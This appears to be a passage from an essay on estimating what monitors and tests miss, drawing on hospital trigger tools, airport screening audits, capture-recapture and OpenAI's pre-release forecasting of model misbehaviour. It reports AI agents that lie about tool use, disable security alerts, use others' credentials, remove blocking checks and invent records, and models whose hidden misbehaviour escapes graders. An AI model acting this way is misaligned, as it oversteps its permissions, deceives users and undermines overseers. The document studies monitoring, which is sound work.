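The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger method, partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to it, but other work has reached a similar conclusion. The *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which concluded that voluntary reports find about 4% of the events that trigger-based review finds. The exact number of events is less certain. Published rates differ widely, and Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why in *Variation in detected adverse events using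 trigger tools*. Classen and colleagues counted injuries whether or not anyone could have prevented them, so their total of 354 events is not a count of mistakes.

### Planting known failures

A random sample is little help when failures are very rare. If one run in 100,000 fails, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no failures. The developer can instead plant known failures, called *seeded failures*, and count how many the monitor finds.

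If the monitor finds 45 of 50 planted failures, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% range of about 78% to 97%. If that rate held in the earlier example, the 40 confirmed failures would imply about 44 in total, of which the monitor missed four. The random audit of the same monitor gave an estimate of 300 missed failures.

Both results can be correct, because a test with planted failures measures sensitivity only for failures like those planted. Suppose that 44 of the 340 failures resemble the planted ones and the monitor catches 40 of them, but it catches none of the other 296, which are of kinds that nobody thought to plant. Its sensitivity is then about 90% for the first group and 12% overall.

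Software engineers have used this idea since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in programs to estimate how many real ones remained. If testers find 80 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity is 80%. If they also find 40 real errors, the program had about 50, so about ten remain. Engineers must then remove all 100 planted errors before release. A later technique, *mutation testing*, avoids the risk of leaving one in by making each small change, such as swapping "greater than" for "less than", in a separate copy of the program.

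In 2005 James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche reported that errors people had planted by hand in their test programs seemed harder to detect than the real ones. A test that used such errors would make testers look worse at finding real errors than they are.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports test their screeners every day with *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. The hit rate is the share of fake threats that a screener finds.

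In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether this hit rate measures what airports think it does. They used four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners. Hit rates reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 fake threats per screener, but only if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was random error.

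A standard formula gives the reliability of a longer test. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.9 ideal when results affect individuals, and reaching it would take about 390 fake threats. That airport planted fake threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect more than 13,000 bags to see that many. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates, and if the test were shorter, those rewards and penalties would often reflect luck.

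The researchers then compared hit rates with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates on fake threats also did better in these tests. An earlier study had found this link in one dataset but not another, so the result is useful evidence that fake threats can identify stronger and weaker screeners. But a screener who finds 80% of fake bombs won't necessarily find 80% of real ones.

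Fake threats may be easier to spot than real ones because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners thought 24% contained visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a weapon placed where no terrorist would put it because it would be too easy to find. About a third of the images had at least one problem. If screeners spotted all of those and 70% of the rest, their hit rate would be 80%, ten points higher than their rate on realistic threats.

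Planting fake threats can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting makes them less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments on whether planted targets help people find the real ones. If they do, an airport's measured sensitivity applies only while it keeps planting. An airport that stopped would lose the measurement, and its screeners would also miss more real threats.

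### Seventy attempts to beat the checkpoint

Covert tests with real objects check more of the system, including metal detectors, body searches and whether staff act on alarms. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt an agent set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

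Three detections in 70 attempts imply a sensitivity of about 4%. Seventy tests are few, but the 95% range is roughly 1% to 12%, so chance could hardly explain such a low result. Outsiders can't check the number, because it comes from officials who had heard the results, and the official figures are classified. It also covers only items that people were trying to hide. Screeners presumably catch a larger share of pocket knives that passengers have forgotten about.

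In *TSA* (2015), John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress how his auditors had tested passenger screening by the Transportation Security Administration. The auditors had no special training, tested eight airports of different sizes and got consistent results. They found failures in equipment, procedures and human judgement, and "layers of security simply missing". A test of whether screeners can find fake guns on an X-ray monitor could not have revealed most of these problems.

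Repeating an independent test can also show whether spending has improved safety. Roth's office tested checked baggage screening in 2014 and concluded that it had not improved since the office's 2009 report, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it in between.

### Comparing two searches

Two people who search the same material separately can estimate what both have missed, without planting anything. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry marks.

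Suppose one reviewer finds 40 failures in a set of AI runs, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40. If she was equally likely to find any failure, her 30 are about half of all the failures, so the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different failures (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about ten that neither reviewer found. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 50 to 70, so the number left could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20.

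The formula assumes that finding a failure on one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up on the other. This assumption fails when both reviewers miss failures for the same reason. If another 40 failures are recorded in a log that neither reviewer opens, the true total is 100, but the estimate is still 60. The estimate is also too low when some failures are obvious and both reviewers find mainly those. It can be too high if the reviewers have different specialities, because their lists will then overlap less. It also rises, from 60 to 80, if the reviewers describe five of the 20 shared failures so differently that nobody matches them.

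The US Census Bureau uses a version of the method after a census to estimate how many people the census missed, by comparing it with a separate survey. The hospital study's counts cannot support such an estimate. The formula needs the overlap between methods, but the counts add up exactly to the total of 393 events, so each event appears under only one method.

Two copies of one language model are a poor choice for the two reviewers, even with different instructions, because they are likely to overlook the same things. A person and a model would be better, though both may still rely on what the tested AI wrote about its own work.

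### Forecasting failures before release

A forecast is another kind of check, because later events can contradict it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI tries to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The company takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A grader, also a language model, checks the replies for 20 unwanted behaviours, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools, and the share of replies that show each behaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations.

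The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It left out business customers, programming sessions and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about those uses.

The researchers compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Nine kinds of forbidden content and three successive releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the hard prompts predicted seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test scored zero every time and couldn't indicate a direction. Both methods did little better than chance on the 14 smaller changes,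 where the simulation got eight right and the hard prompts got nine.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table shows four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Measured rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
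| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a drop of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. The researchers mainly blame differences between the simulation and the real product, and say they have since fixed the likely source. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

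Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. They beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer cannot use the simulation only for the large changes, because nobody knows before the release which changes will be large.

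Forecasts and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 comparisons, calculated on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecaster could achieve a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are usually common, because the most common of the 20 behaviours occurred almost 150 times as often in GPT-5.4 as the rarest.

The team registered its hypotheses and scoring rules in advance. It improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, then registered new forecasts before looking at the production results. It also corrected a baseline error that had favoured its own method. These steps make it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards and are part of the reason the disappointing result is public.

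Simulated conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of production transcripts and a similar share of simulated ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal programming sessions, the team used one language model to imitate the responses of the agents' tools and another to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. The second model mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time at first. Once the imitator had access to resources such as the original session and the matching code, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

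### The same grader on both sides

The production results are independent of the forecast in one important way, since real users decide what to ask the new model. But GPT-5 graded the replies both before and after the release. If the grader's sensitivity for a behaviour is s, the true rate in the simulation is p and the true rate in production is q, then, ignoring false alarms,

forecast / measured rate = sp / sq = p / q

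Comparing the forecast with the production count doesn't reveal the grader's sensitivity, because the grader misses the same share of failures in both. If a behaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches a fifth of the cases, the forecast and the production count will both be 20. The forecast looks perfect, although both numbers omit four fifths of the failures.

A change in sensitivity is harder to spot. Suppose a new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one, but its misbehaviour is so well hidden that the grader catches 25% of cases instead of 50%. The measured rate will be the same for both models, and the simulation will correctly predict no change. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its own grader's counts. To find out how many failures the grader misses, people would have to read a random sample of the replies it passed, or plant subtle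 failures among them.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's graders work, because OpenAI had checked them for earlier safety reports. The researchers acknowledge that finding deception often depends on being able to see a model's intentions in its written reasoning, and that these may be less visible in future models.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation. The team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat version correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons. An outside group could use its own grader, which would remove one shared blind spot, but it would normally lack access to the model's reasoning and to the production data needed to check the forecast.

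### Fixed tests, real use and deliberate searches

In December 2026, OpenAI described how it uses three kinds of evidence with different weaknesses to measure whether its models behave as intended.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a new model does better or worse on a known problem | Problems that nobody has written a test for, or how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
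| Observation of training and real use | Failures during real work, including unexpected ones | Failures that monitors miss, that safeguards cut short or that are too rare to have happened yet |
| AI auditors that search for failures | That a rare or severe failure is possible, and whether safeguards catch it | How often it happens in ordinary use |

Observation revealed a failure that a test designer might not have imagined. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it treated the instruction as covering them too. But OpenAI's staff use its models in unusual ways, so a low failure rate inside the company may not hold for customers. Safeguards also limit what observers can learn, because when one blocks an agent's first forbidden step, nobody sees whether the agent would have taken a second.

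The auditors are AI agents with a large computing budget. They alter tasks, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because an auditor chooses its attempts to provoke failures, finding ten in 1,000 attempts does not establish a failure rate of 1%. If it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how skilfully it searched.

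OpenAI turns some of the auditors' discoveries into fixed tests, which makes it possible to track a problem from one model to the next. But if developers train against a test, they need new searches to find out whether the behaviour has gone or has only moved to situations the test doesn't cover.

In all three methods, a company evaluates its own models. The methods use different data and techniques, so one can catch what another misses, but none is independent of the company's interest in releasing the model.

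### When replacing the test is not enough

When a test stops being informative, developers usually write a harder one. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this treats each failure as a problem with that one test. Developers compete on the new test just as they did on the old one. They study it, its questions leak into training data and models adapt to it, so it stops being informative for the same reasons.

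Gasser and colleagues want some institutions to examine the tests instead of the models. These institutions would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, or scores that rise without better results in real use. Every major test would lose its official standing on a set date unless someone showed that it still tracked the danger. Several evaluators with different incentives would do the work, so that no single company or agency could capture the process.

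They compare the situation with the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred pictures after its launch in 1990 because its main mirror was about two thousandths of a millimetre out of shape. The manufacturer had measured the mirror with great precision, but the measuring instrument was wrong, so more measurements with it would only have confirmed the error. An official inquiry found that two cruder instruments had revealed the problem before launch and that the manufacturer had dismissed them as less accurate. A rough check can therefore be more useful than a precise one if it doesn't share the faults of the original measurement.

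The essay argues more convincingly that tests need testing than that every metric inevitably decays under enough pressure. OpenAI's test of whether agents respect warnings still helped to rank models, even though the models behaved differently in production. The proposal also has a practical gap, because the new body needs another measurement of a danger to learn whether a test still tracks it. Random audits, planted failures and comparisons between separate searches can supply one, but somebody has to pay for them and give the body access. Gasser and colleagues say that today's institutions cannot do this work.

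### What makes a check independent

A second check is useful to the extent that it misses different failures from the first. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of failures. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they work from the same records in the same way, both may miss the same 10%, and the second review would then raise confidence without catching any more failures.

Different data can reveal failures that even the most careful review of the original records would miss. Roth's office compared a list of more than 900,000 airport workers who could enter secure areas with a counterterrorism database, and found 73 active workers with terrorism-related codes. The TSA had missed them because rules on sharing information prevented it from receiving all of these codes. The auditors needed 18 months to get permission for the comparison.

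An independent check can find more of what was missed if it uses a different method from the original test. An outside auditor who reruns a developer's tests with the developer's grader can catch arithmetic mistakes and fraud, but will miss whatever the grader misses. Engineers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by putting instruments on the cars and driving them on the road, rather than repeating the laboratory test.

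Incentives are harder to separate. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and an inspector who gains attention from scandals has a reason to be harsh. Every auditor has interests, so it helps to have several whose interests conflict. Auditors also need a right to see the records. In 2015 the US Justice Department argued that a law giving inspectors general access to "all records" did not cover every record. Roth objected that this would let the people being audited decide what the auditors could see.

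Finally, somebody must be free to publish the result. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth said the TSA's internal tests had already shown failures similar to those his auditors found. Yet change came only after an outside office reported the failures to the head of the department, who demanded a plan within 24 hours. Publishing every detail would be risky, because smugglers could use a list of methods that worked. Roth's office gave the classified report to the department and to Congress, so people with power over the agency could read it. AI developers could likewise restrict the details of an attack to people with oversight power, while letting the auditor publish the failure rate and its uncertainty without the developer's approval.

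### The cost of checking, and who checks the auditor

Independent checks cost more than automatically collected metrics. Chart review needs two or three trained people and a physician, and capture-recapture requires paying two reviewers to search the same material. Reading random AI conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, and planting failures can be dangerous. A hospital can't give patients the wrong drug to test whether staff notice, though it could plant an error in a simulated record.

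An organisation can limit the cost by matching the method to the question. A small random audit is enough to discover that a monitor misses most failures. Planted cases can show each week whether the monitor has become worse at catching familiar problems. Covert tests of the whole system can be informative even if they are rare, as the 70 attempts at US airports were. AI evaluators still put far more resources into testing before release than into monitoring afterwards, according to a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cited by Gasser and colleagues. Some of the money for these checks could therefore come from pre-release testing.

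Independent checks can also be unreliable. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the TSA had judged one of its own two covert testing programmes unreliable. The programme's pass rates had probably overstated how well screeners performed. The TSA hired a contractor to run independent tests for comparison. The report also found that many airports' records of fake X-ray threats were incomplete, partly because of incompatible software, and that the TSA had not analysed them nationally.

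When failures are rare, having a second auditor repeat a small part of the first one's work is a weak test. A random tenth of the 1,000 unflagged runs would most likely contain none of the three failures the reviewers found, and few or none of any they overlooked. Planting known failures is a better test. If someone else hides 20 among the 1,000 runs and the reviewers find 16, their sensitivity is about 80%, which raises the estimate of missed failures from 300 to 375. The reviewers must not know which runs are planted.
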